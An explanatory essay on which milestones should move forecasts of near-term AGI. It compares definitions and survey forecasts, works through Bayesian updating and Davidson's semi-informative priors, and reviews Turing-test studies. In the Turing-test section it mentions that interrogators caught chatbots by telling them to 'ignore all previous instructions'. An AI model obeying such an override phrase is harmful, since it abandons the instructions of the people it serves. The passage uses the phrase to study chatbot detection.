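# Which milestones should change a forecast of near-term AGI: adult-level chatbots, child-level systems and brain simulations

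## The question and the ideas it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive work. People disagree strongly about when it will arrive, if it ever does, and serious estimates from 2026 range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Companies, governments and researchers should plan very differently depending on which date they believe. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), the software engineer Steve Newman put the arrival date at the top of his list of questions that underlie disagreements about AI policy, because so many other decisions depend on it.

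Nobody can observe the date of AGI's arrival in advance, so forecasters look for milestones. A milestone is an observable event that a forecaster describes beforehand and then treats as evidence about that date. It can be a benchmark score, a product launch or a laboratory result.

Which of three very different milestones, if it happened tomorrow, should most change a forecaster's expectations about near-term AGI? The first is a chatbot or app that matches an ordinary adult. The second is a system with only the abilities of a child. The third is a simulation of a whole human brain that runs on a single GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip on which companies train and run most AI models).

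How closely a milestone resembles AGI is a poor guide to how much it should change a forecast. The adult-level chatbot is the natural guess because it looks most like AGI, but an event can look a lot like AGI and still be one that nearly everybody expected, including the people who think AGI is decades away. Such an event gives nobody much reason to change their mind. Which milestones matter also depends on what the forecaster means by AGI, and the definitions differ in substance.

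### Three definitions of AGI

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a November review of the latest forecasts, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that "different people are talking about different things." Some people are predicting when a new capability will arrive, some when its effects will reach the physical world, and some when human decisions will no longer make a practical difference. Even those predicting a capability use different thresholds for it.

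Newman defines AGI in economic terms, as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs that people create in the future. When machines took over farm labour, people moved into factories and offices. If AI took over today's office jobs and people again found other work, AI would have to master that work too before it met Newman's definition. Read literally, the definition also covers physical work. Software that could do every desk job would still leave nursing, plumbing and construction to people, and those add up to far more than 5% of the economy.

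The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), excludes physical work from its definition of AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It is compared with how well people performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if workers improve. This definition is more lenient than Newman's on price, since a system that did a lawyer's work at four times the lawyer's fee could meet it but would fail his test. It is stricter on quality, because a system can replace an average worker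 without being better than nine in ten professionals.

The survey's panellists forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, rather than whether it will exist, so their forecasts also include the time it takes to convince experts. A footnote on the same page sets a stricter standard, under which AI must beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Panellists who followed the footnote would presumably give later dates than those who followed the main text.

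Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts from its users, bases its questions on whether a single system can pass a fixed set of tests, with no judgments about the economy. The tests include exam questions, a conversation with human judges and, in the more demanding version, a physical assembly task. Anyone can check the result, but a system might pass every test and still be unable to hold down a job for a month. AI might also be doing most of the world's office work before anyone builds the robot for the assembly task.

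A chatbot that talks, reasons and remembers as well as an ordinary adult but has no body would be a good part of the way to passing Metaculus's tests. It would fall well short of the Forecasting Research Institute's bar, because an ordinary adult does not match a 90th-percentile actuary, let alone 90th-percentile performers in every field. It might replace many clerical workers and still be far from the 95% that Newman's standard requires. Depending on the definition they use, forecasters would therefore see this chatbot as close to AGI or as a rather distant sign of it.

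### From a prior to a posterior

A forecaster's beliefs about when AGI will arrive can be written in full as an arrival distribution, which gives a probability for each period and a probability that AGI never arrives, all adding up to 100%. A single year is a poor summary of these beliefs.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey comes close to supplying one. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each of those chances by 80% gives an overall probability of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% before 2100, which leaves 20% for 2100 or later, or never. These figures are approximate, since they combine the medians of separate answers and may not match any one expert's beliefs. The year 2050 is the midpoint only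 if AGI comes this century. The panel's overall probability does not pass 50% until about 2057, assuming it rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065.

What a forecaster believes before learning of a milestone is the prior, and what the forecaster should believe afterwards is the posterior. The likelihood ratio connects them. It is the probability of the milestone if AGI is near, divided by the probability of the same milestone if AGI is not near. ("Near" needs a date to mean anything, so say by 2039.) Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability theory that covers this step, is simplest in terms of odds:

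posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The panel's 20% probability of AGI by 2039 gives odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. If a milestone occurs that was four times as probable in a world where AGI arrives by 2039 as in a world where it doesn't, the odds are multiplied by 4. They become 1/4 × 4 = 1, or 1 to 1, which raises the probability from 20% to 50%.

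The milestone's overall probability doesn't affect this calculation. An event with an 80% chance if AGI is near and a 20% chance otherwise has a likelihood ratio of 4, and so does an event with chances of 4% and 1%. A ratio of 1 should leave the forecast unchanged, however much publicity the event gets, and a ratio below 1 should lower the probability of AGI by the stated date.

The updated forecast also depends on the prior. Someone who initially gave AGI by 2039 a one-in-a-thousand chance would be at about 0.4% after the same milestone. They would have multiplied their odds by four, as the panel would, but to an onlooker they would seem to have ignored the news.

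The ratio is hard to estimate because there are no past AGIs from which to count how often a brain simulation came first. A forecaster has to imagine both kinds of world and judge how likely the milestone would be in each, and careful people will reach different estimates.

### Where the forecasts stand

The newest of the well-known forecasts, and among the most aggressive, is from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The group mostly forecasts a series of narrower milestones. Its August 2026 update concentrated on the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. With the more capable Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The most capable, Top-Expert-Dominating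 AI, at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and is what the group means by AGI.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave new dates for the upper two rungs. These dates appear below, alongside the panel's figures and those in Metaculus's list of questions as of July 26, 2026.

| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Condition | Forecast |
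|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2047 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | One system passes the harder set of tests | None | October 2032 |
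| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | One system passes the easier set of tests ("weakly general AI") | None | August 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

A forecast's conditions deserve as much attention as its dates. Someone might accept a 50% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 if nobody slows down. If they also think there is a 30% chance that governments or companies will slow down, and that no such system would then arrive in time, their overall forecast is 35%. The AI Futures Project was unclear about this until August, when it conceded that its documentation implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its authors had been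 assuming none.

The panel survey and the Metaculus figures also predate the evidence that most changed Lifland and colleagues' forecasts, a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The panel's forecasts may well have changed since the spring. The next survey wave, which the institute reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models instead, so the spring figures appear to be the panel's latest on AGI.

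Simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate of AI's contribution. The apparent agreement between these methods is limited support for the 2027 dates, because much of the input describes a single company, and some of it is staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which Lifland and colleagues admit may be too high. They also say that they wrote quickly and could not settle why their earlier model had failed to anticipate the acceleration. Mowshowitz, who had the same METR report, puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

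Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the trend lines themselves are misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses new data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that the real research tasks AI can complete there are much shorter than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results would imply. Naam finds that this gap widened at OpenAI between June and October. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published equally detailed figures, so his argument does not directly contradict METR's estimate. It gives good reason to doubt that benchmark trends carry over to messy work, but weaker reason to doubt that Anthropic has sped up.

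No comparably recent forecast uses Newman's definition. In January 2025, he wrote that he struggled to imagine AGI of his kind before the end of 2028, even in the fastest scenario he could defend, barring a run of lucky breakthroughs. In his slowest scenario, the general order of things is still intact in 2035. Other forecasts circulate without a definition. Inc. Russia reported on November 29 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, but it did not explain what would count as AGI. Forecasts from famous people or large panels are not necessarily accurate. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of experts by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, found none of their forecasts especially reliable.

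Differences in definition don't explain the gap between forecasts of the late 2020s and forecasts of mid-century. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding on quality as the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, yet its forecasters expect it decades sooner. The institute's requirements that the system be on sale, affordable and acknowledged by a majority of the panel might account for a few years of the gap, as might the chance of a slowdown and the age of the survey. Most of the rest looks like real disagreement about how AI will develop.

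A milestone may not narrow the disagreement between forecasters who start from different probabilities, even if they agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI before 2028 a 50% chance and another gives it 2%, and both accept that some event has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of it. If both update correctly, the first moves to 80% and the second to about 7.5%, so the gap between them grows from 48 percentage points to more than 70.

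## How a milestone changes a forecast, step by step

A likelihood ratio compares two possibilities, that AGI arrives by a certain date and that it doesn't. An arrival distribution covers more than two, and a single observation changes all their probabilities at once, but the arithmetic is only slightly harder.

### One observation, three periods

An invented forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a 40% chance of arriving from 2031 to 2045, and a 40% chance of arriving later or never. The forecaster also picks a milestone and estimates that it had a 0.6 chance of happening by now if AGI is coming by the end of 2030, a 0.3 chance if AGI is coming from 2031 to 2045, and a 0.1 chance if AGI is coming later or never. These last three chances add up to 1 only by coincidence, because each assumes a different arrival time for AGI. An event that was certain to happen regardless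 of when AGI arrives would have a chance of 1 in all three cases.

The prior divides 100 possible futures into three groups. AGI arrives by 2030 in 20 of them, between 2031 and 2045 in 40, and after 2045 or never in the other 40. The milestone occurs in 12 futures in the first group, 12 in the second and 4 in the third, so 28 futures include it and 72 do not. A forecaster who sees the milestone can rule out the 72 and look at how the remaining 28 are split among the three groups.

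| | By 2030 | 2031–2045 | Later or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Futures with the milestone | 12 | 12 | 4 | 28 |
| Forecast after seeing it | 43% | 43% | 14% | 100% |
| Futures without the milestone | 8 | 28 | 36 | 72 |
| Forecast after not seeing it | 11% | 39% | 50% | 100% |

Seeing the milestone more than doubles the probability of AGI by 2030. Nearly all of the increase comes from "later or never", and the middle period's probability hardly changes. If the forecaster spreads that middle probability evenly over the period's fifteen years, the median arrival date moves from early 2042 to mid-2033.

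The odds formula gives the same answer for 2030. The milestone had a 0.6 chance if AGI arrives by then and an average chance of 0.2 if it doesn't (halfway between 0.3 and 0.1, because the two later periods have equal weight). The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, and odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, or 43%. But the 0.2 depends on how the forecaster divided up the years after 2030. Someone who also gave AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, but put the other 80% on "later or never", would get a ratio of 6 and end up at 60%. It is worth writing down the whole distribution before updating it, because these two forecasters end up far apart even though they started with the same chance of AGI by 2030 and agreed on how likely the milestone was in each period.

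### When the milestone doesn't happen

If the milestone hasn't happened, the forecaster keeps the other 72 futures. The probability of AGI by 2030 falls to 11%, and "later or never" rises to 50%. The essay *Absence of Evidence* argues that, contrary to the common saying, absence of evidence can be evidence of absence. It defines an observation as evidence for a hypothesis if the observation is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. In the essay's example, people have explored most of the world's land, so somebody would probably have seen a unicorn if unicorns existed.

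How much a milestone's absence should change a forecast depends on how likely the milestone was to have happened by now. In the invented example, the milestone's absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 to 0.8, which halves the odds of AGI by 2030. A milestone with a 4% chance of happening if AGI is near and a 1% chance otherwise would be strong evidence if it happened, but its absence has a ratio of 96 to 99, so each year without it barely changes the forecast.

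The two possible results balance exactly. There is a 28% chance of moving to 43% and a 72% chance of moving to 11%, and the weighted average is 12% plus 8%, which is the 20% the forecaster started with. The other two columns also average back to 40% each. Read the Sequences' *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay from an online collection about reasoning, gives the general rule its name. The average of the forecaster's possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the present one:

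P(AGI by 2030) = P(AGI by 2030 | seen) × P(seen) + P(AGI by 2030 | not seen) × P(not seen)

The vertical bar means "given that". If success at a milestone would raise the forecast, failure has to lower it. The essay's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published an attack on the trials in 1631. The judges took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches were supposed to take care to appear virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. Someone who treats every impressive AI product as a sign that AGI is close, and every disappointing one as a brief delay, is reasoning the same way.

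The rule also limits how far a forecaster can expect to move. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold (Carlsmith 2023, *Predictable updating about AI risk*). If a forecaster at 20% thought they were more than 50% likely to be at 40% next year, the average of their possible future forecasts, weighted by likelihood, would be above 20% even if every other outcome took them to zero.

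A forecast also shouldn't waver too often. One reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that a forecast of 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of rising to 30%, and a forecast of 30% has at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%, so the chance of ten such round trips in a row is under half a percent. A commentator whose forecast swings back and forth with each month's headlines is probably reacting to the tone of the coverage more than to evidence.

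A forecast can still drift steadily in one direction. The post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes a hypothetical person who believes that either AI will cause a catastrophe or somebody will, at some random moment, work out how to make it safe. Each month without a solution makes catastrophe slightly more likely, so this person's estimate of the risk rises a little almost every month. A small chance of a very large fall, if somebody finds the solution, balances these increases. Forecasts of AGI by 2030 can drift downwards in the same way. Most uneventful months should lower them a little, and the small chance of a large rise if AGI arrives balances these decreases.

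The rule doesn't apply to the median year, which is the figure headlines about forecasts usually quote. In the invented example, the median moves to mid-2033 if the milestone happens and to the end of 2045 if it doesn't. The weighted average of those dates is about three months later than the forecaster's original median. With a more lopsided distribution, the gap could be large even if nobody had made a mistake.

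Forecasters can also apply the rule in reverse to check their own numbers. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes a method she developed with Rajashree Agrawal for getting experts to spell out what they believe. The expert first gives a rough probability for the main question, then estimates how likely some related event is and what the main probability would be with and without it. Combining these estimates often gives a different answer from the first one. In Molly's example, an expert who starts at 10% ends at 13%. If thinking about the related event changed the expert's mind, the event is probably important, so Molly doesn't treat the mismatch as an error to hide.

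### Milestones that arrive on schedule

For a milestone that the forecaster expects by now in almost any future, the chances might instead be 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85. Seeing it raises the probability of AGI by 2030 only from 20% to about 21%, because the forecaster had already allowed for the success. Not seeing it, which has an 11% chance, cuts the probability to 9%.

An event that a forecaster already expects can't raise the forecast much. If the forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, it happens in 90 of the 100 imaginary futures, and AGI arrives by 2030 in at most 20 of those. Seeing the event therefore can't raise the forecast above about 22% (20 out of 90).

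The date a milestone is reached is also evidence. Nearly everyone might expect a benchmark to be beaten eventually but disagree about whether that will take two years or fifteen. If it takes two, the evidence is how soon it happened. A forecaster who recorded only that it would happen, without a date, can't tell afterwards whether it happened earlier than they expected.

Carlsmith thinks people regularly fail at this. When a new model such as GPT-4 improves on the last one, many people who weren't worried about an AI catastrophe become much more worried. (He is writing about catastrophe, not arrival dates, but the arithmetic is the same.) The reaction makes sense for anyone who didn't expect AI to improve so quickly. Anyone who did should already have included the improvement in their forecast, and Carlsmith says he has caught himself making the same mistake. He thinks this happens because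 people can hold a belief in the abstract without really feeling it. He compares them to young men who sign up for a war knowing that trenches are horrible and that friends will probably die, and who are still shocked when they get there. In the same way, an AI system that someone can talk to feels like new information even when it only makes an old prediction more vivid.

### Milestones that come together

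Suppose the forecaster has seen the first milestone and now gives probabilities of 43%, 43% and 14%. A few months later, a rival company's system passes the same exam. Once one company has passed, others usually do too. Given the first milestone, the second therefore had a probability of 0.9 if AGI arrives by 2030, 0.9 if it arrives between 2031 and 2045, and 0.8 if it comes later or never. The forecast moves to 43.5%, 43.5% and 13%. The second milestone might get as much press as the first, but it adds about half a percentage point to the probability of AGI by 2030.

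Treating the second milestone as fresh evidence would count the same discovery twice. If the second milestone taken alone also had chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a forecaster who forgot its connection to the first would use those numbers again and arrive at 64% for AGI by 2030. With five or six connected benchmarks, the same mistake would make the forecaster nearly certain on the basis of one discovery.

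We would learn more if the second milestone failed to follow. The chances of that are only 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and it would lower the 43% to 37.5%.

Opinions can be connected in the same way. A comment under *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes someone who hears one person after another announce a new belief but doesn't hear why. Each announcement justifies a small update. But if all of these people read the same technical result, a listener who updates on each announcement will overshoot, and should partly reverse the change rather than extrapolate the trend. The same caution applies to resignation letters and revised timelines from researchers who all talk to each other.

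Two careful forecasters may disagree about which milestones are connected. Molly describes one person who thinks in terms of a single broad idea, such as how competent institutions are, and another who judges each institution separately. Two questions that seem nearly identical to the first person are separate and both important to the second. Likewise, a forecaster who believes one general ability is behind all of AI's test results will see a run of passed tests as one piece of evidence, while someone who thinks each skill needs its own breakthrough will count several.

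### Tests with shortcuts, and milestones that are already AGI

Sometimes a forecaster learns after the fact that a system could pass a test without the ability it was meant to measure, for example because the answers had leaked into the training data. The forecaster should then go back to the original prior and redo the calculation with corrected chances of passing. Suppose the shortcut gave a system that would otherwise have failed a 50% chance of passing, in any kind of world. The chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.8, 0.65 and 0.55. The likelihood ratio for AGI by 2030 drops from 3 to about 1.3, and the forecast, which had risen from 20% to 43%, falls to 25%.

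The forecast stays a little above 20% because the system might have passed without using the shortcut. If somebody then removes the shortcut and the system fails, the real milestone hasn't happened. The forecaster should then go to 11%, the figure for not seeing the milestone. This is below the original forecast, even though the system passed the test when the shortcut was available.

Other corrections can also change the value of old evidence. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay remembers an argument for long timelines from about 2018 to 2021. OpenAI had reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so growth would have to stop, and progress would stall unless AGI came first. This reader says the doubling time was really about six to ten months, which meant growth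 could last longer than people had thought.

A milestone may also meet the forecaster's chosen definition of AGI. Its probability is then 1 if AGI has arrived and 0 if it hasn't, so the calculation returns 100%. That result is correct but useless as a forecast, because the question has already been settled. Molly therefore rules out any related event whose criteria overlap with the main question's, including disguised versions such as "AGI arrives and something else happens too".

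Partial overlap is easier to miss. A chatbot that passed the conversation with human judges in Metaculus's tests would have met part of the question's requirements. A forecaster should first cross off that part, then separately estimate how much the success changes the odds of passing the remaining tests. For the Forecasting Research Institute's question about professional work, passing the same conversation test would be ordinary evidence.

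### A prior for something that has never happened

The 20% in the invented example was arbitrary, but real forecasters need a reasoned starting point. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) derives one by asking what someone would reasonably believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop launched AI as a research field, and had since learned only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI hadn't arrived. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

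In the simplest version, each year of research is a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Each failed year makes higher values of that chance less plausible, so the forecaster's estimate falls, even though the chance itself stays the same.

The oldest method of this sort is Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations, then uses the fraction of successes as the chance of success next time. From 1956 to 2020 there were 64 failed years, so the chance for the next year is 1 in 66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%. But the rule gives implausibly high chances for the early years. At the start, the researchers at Dartmouth would have had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, or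 99% within ten if they had counted in months instead of years.

Davidson keeps the method and lets the forecaster choose the imaginary observations. With α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures, the estimate after n real failures is α / (α + β + n). Dividing the top and bottom by α gives

chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (γ + n/α)

where γ is (α + β)/α, or 1 divided by the chance the forecaster gave to the very first trial. Laplace's rule is the special case with γ = 2 and α = 1. Davidson mostly keeps α at 1 and changes the first-year chance:

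| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year, after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

Past failures to build AGI lower a forecast most for people who began as optimists. A forecaster using Laplace's rule has lowered the yearly chance by 97% from its starting value, while someone who began at 1 in 1,000 has lowered it by 6%. The long record of failure is therefore a poor argument for dismissing AGI altogether. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at around 1% is relying mainly on a belief that it was always going to be extremely hard to build.

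The number α sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, gives an example in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), its visual guide to the report. If the chance starts at 1 in 100, a hundred failures lower it to 1 in 200 when α is 1, but only to 1 in 110 when α is 10. The guide mistakenly gives Davidson's best guess for the first-year chance as 4%. His figure is 1 in 300, and 4% is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.

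The forecast depends mostly on that first-year chance, which Davidson put between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He based this range on how long ambitious scientific projects have taken (a median of 75 years in eleven successful examples), how often technology transforms working life, and how quickly mathematicians settle famous conjectures (about 1 in 170 per year). He describes all of his arguments for the range as fairly weak. The forecast also depends on what counts as a trial. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total research effort so far, or in the computing power of the largest training run, many more trials happen per year when spending is growing fast. The central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% if trials are defined by research effort, and to 15% if they are defined by computing power. Davidson gave these three versions equal weight, set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI can't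 be built, and reached 8% overall, with a reasonable range of 1% to 18%.

Those weights also have to change when AGI fails to arrive. The calculation is the same as for the three periods, with rival theories in place of periods. A forecaster might start by giving equal weight to three theories, which put the chance of AGI in the first year at 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The probability of 64 years in a row without AGI is about 12% on the first theory, 61% on the second and 94% on the third. After those years, the weights are 7%, 36% and 56%.

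In some searches, each failure raises the chance that the next try will succeed, even as it lowers the overall chance of success. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) studied such searches in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. For example, a key might have a 10% chance of being in each of a desk's six drawers and a 40% chance of being somewhere else. After five empty drawers, the chance that it is in the sixth has doubled to 20%, but the chance that it is in the desk at all has dropped from 60% to 20%. AGI research would be like this if there were a known, short list of approaches to try. Davidson's framework assumes neither such a list nor a date by which AGI must arrive, and he recommends a different kind of distribution to anyone who is confident of an end-point.

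Connected evidence can distort this calculation too. In one variation, AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own Laplace prior. If three of them are still missing after 64 years, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to 0.8%. But this assumes that the achievements are independent, which Davidson points out is extreme. Even if researchers had completed 997 of a thousand achievements, those successes would not raise the estimated chance of completing the last three.

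The framework's larger weakness is that it leaves out milestones. By the end of 2026 the count of failed years will be 70, and a forecaster who began at 1 in 300 will have gone from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The forecaster would have made the same adjustment if AI research had produced nothing since 2020. The result is therefore a bad forecast by itself, but a useful baseline for measuring how much other evidence changes the forecast. Davidson's 8% for 2036 fell to 4.6% when he assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, which proved correct. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied about 20% by 2039. If we ignore the three extra years and the differences in definition, moving from 4.6% to 20% takes a likelihood ratio of about 5. Someone who accepts both figures is giving roughly that much combined weight to everything AI systems have learned to do. A forecaster who starts from the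 experts' 20% has therefore already counted the chatbots released before the survey, and multiplying the odds for them again would count them twice.

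## A chatbot that matches an adult

A chatbot could match an adult in at least three ways. It could pass for one in conversation, score like one on tests, or do whatever one can do at a keyboard. Existing systems pass for adults in short conversations and beat most adults on many tests. Nobody has shown a system that can do everything an adult does at a keyboard. Such a system would be so close to AGI that how much it should change a forecast would depend almost entirely on how AGI is defined.

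### Passing for an adult in conversation

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place. As *Who are you?* (2026) explains, Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when both players were people. He also predicted that, with the machines of around 2000, interrogators would choose correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. People often mistake this prediction for the pass mark.

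In the version that most researchers now treat as standard, the interrogator looks for the human instead of the woman. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this version with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their first results came out in 2025. The interrogator typed to a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The median game had eight messages.

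Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts, the written instructions that a model gets before a conversation starts. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they added some background such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also gave it a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human.

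| System | 5 minutes, persona prompt | 5 minutes, minimal prompt | 15 minutes, persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA (needs no prompt) | 23% | – | 17% |

At 50%, interrogators do no better than guessing. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt scored well above that, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real human. The undergraduates could quiz each other about campus life and were harder to fool than the Prolific group, but GPT-4.5 still won 69% of its games with them.

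The 15-minute games, a replication with 205 new participants, answer the complaint that five minutes is too short. They included GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. Another objection is that the successful models had been tested only with Americans, in English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model has since passed in Finland, in Finnish, which has much less training text than English. It also notes that other versions of the test have produced different results.

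All of this is good evidence that chatbots can pass for adults in a short exchange of messages, but much weaker evidence of adult intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts as interrogators or offer a reward for being right.

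The models also needed a person to tell them which character to play. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says they can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes. He thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, because the models won by making human mistakes rather than by showing how much they knew.

### Longer conversations and harder judges

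A bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor sets a much harder test. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. The rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) require three judges to each interview four candidates, a computer and three human "foils", for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of typed conversation in a single trial. The candidates may invent life stories, and the judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation.

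The computer must meet two conditions to pass. At least two of the three judges must label it human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

The ranking means that even a perfect imitator could lose. If the judges could only guess, the computer would finish in the top two of four candidates about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour, so a single failed trial would be weak evidence against it. But each session includes at least three trials, and Kurzweil can call sessions before 2029 if he finds the money.

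Kapor argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that to pass the Turing test, a computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person. A two-hour conversation with a determined judge comes closer to testing this than eight messages of small talk, because the judge can teach the candidate something and return to it later, or check a story for contradictions. But a system that can remember one long conversation could pass without being able to learn a job.

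Conversation is only one of the conditions in the two AGI questions on Metaculus. The easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, asks for one unified system that meets four conditions, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily meet. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists them:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which the system has to convince judges that its human rival is the machine
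- score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test that requires knowledge about the world
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

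Language models are now far past the level of the SAT and the Winograd questions. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the conversation would be the hardest condition because it was the only one with an opponent. The results from San Diego make that condition look much easier. By 2025, a trader on the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was betting against success because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single system. Those two conditions and a formal run of the conversation test seem to remain. In July 2026, Metaculus's forecasters still put the date in August 2028, so they evidently didn't think any system had met all four conditions.

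More of the harder question's requirements remain unmet. A copy of the question on Manifold, another forecasting site, is titled *When will the first general AI system be devised* and describes a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text. A system that passes for a human in 15 minutes of typed messages falls well short of that, and it must also complete the physical assembly task. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Large language models pass the Turing test* thought this stricter version was still a useful measure of AGI and that the five-minute version probably wasn't.

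### Scoring like an adult on tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its scoring is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones, and it adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. Ten abilities, not including physical skills, are worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 is AGI.

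| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
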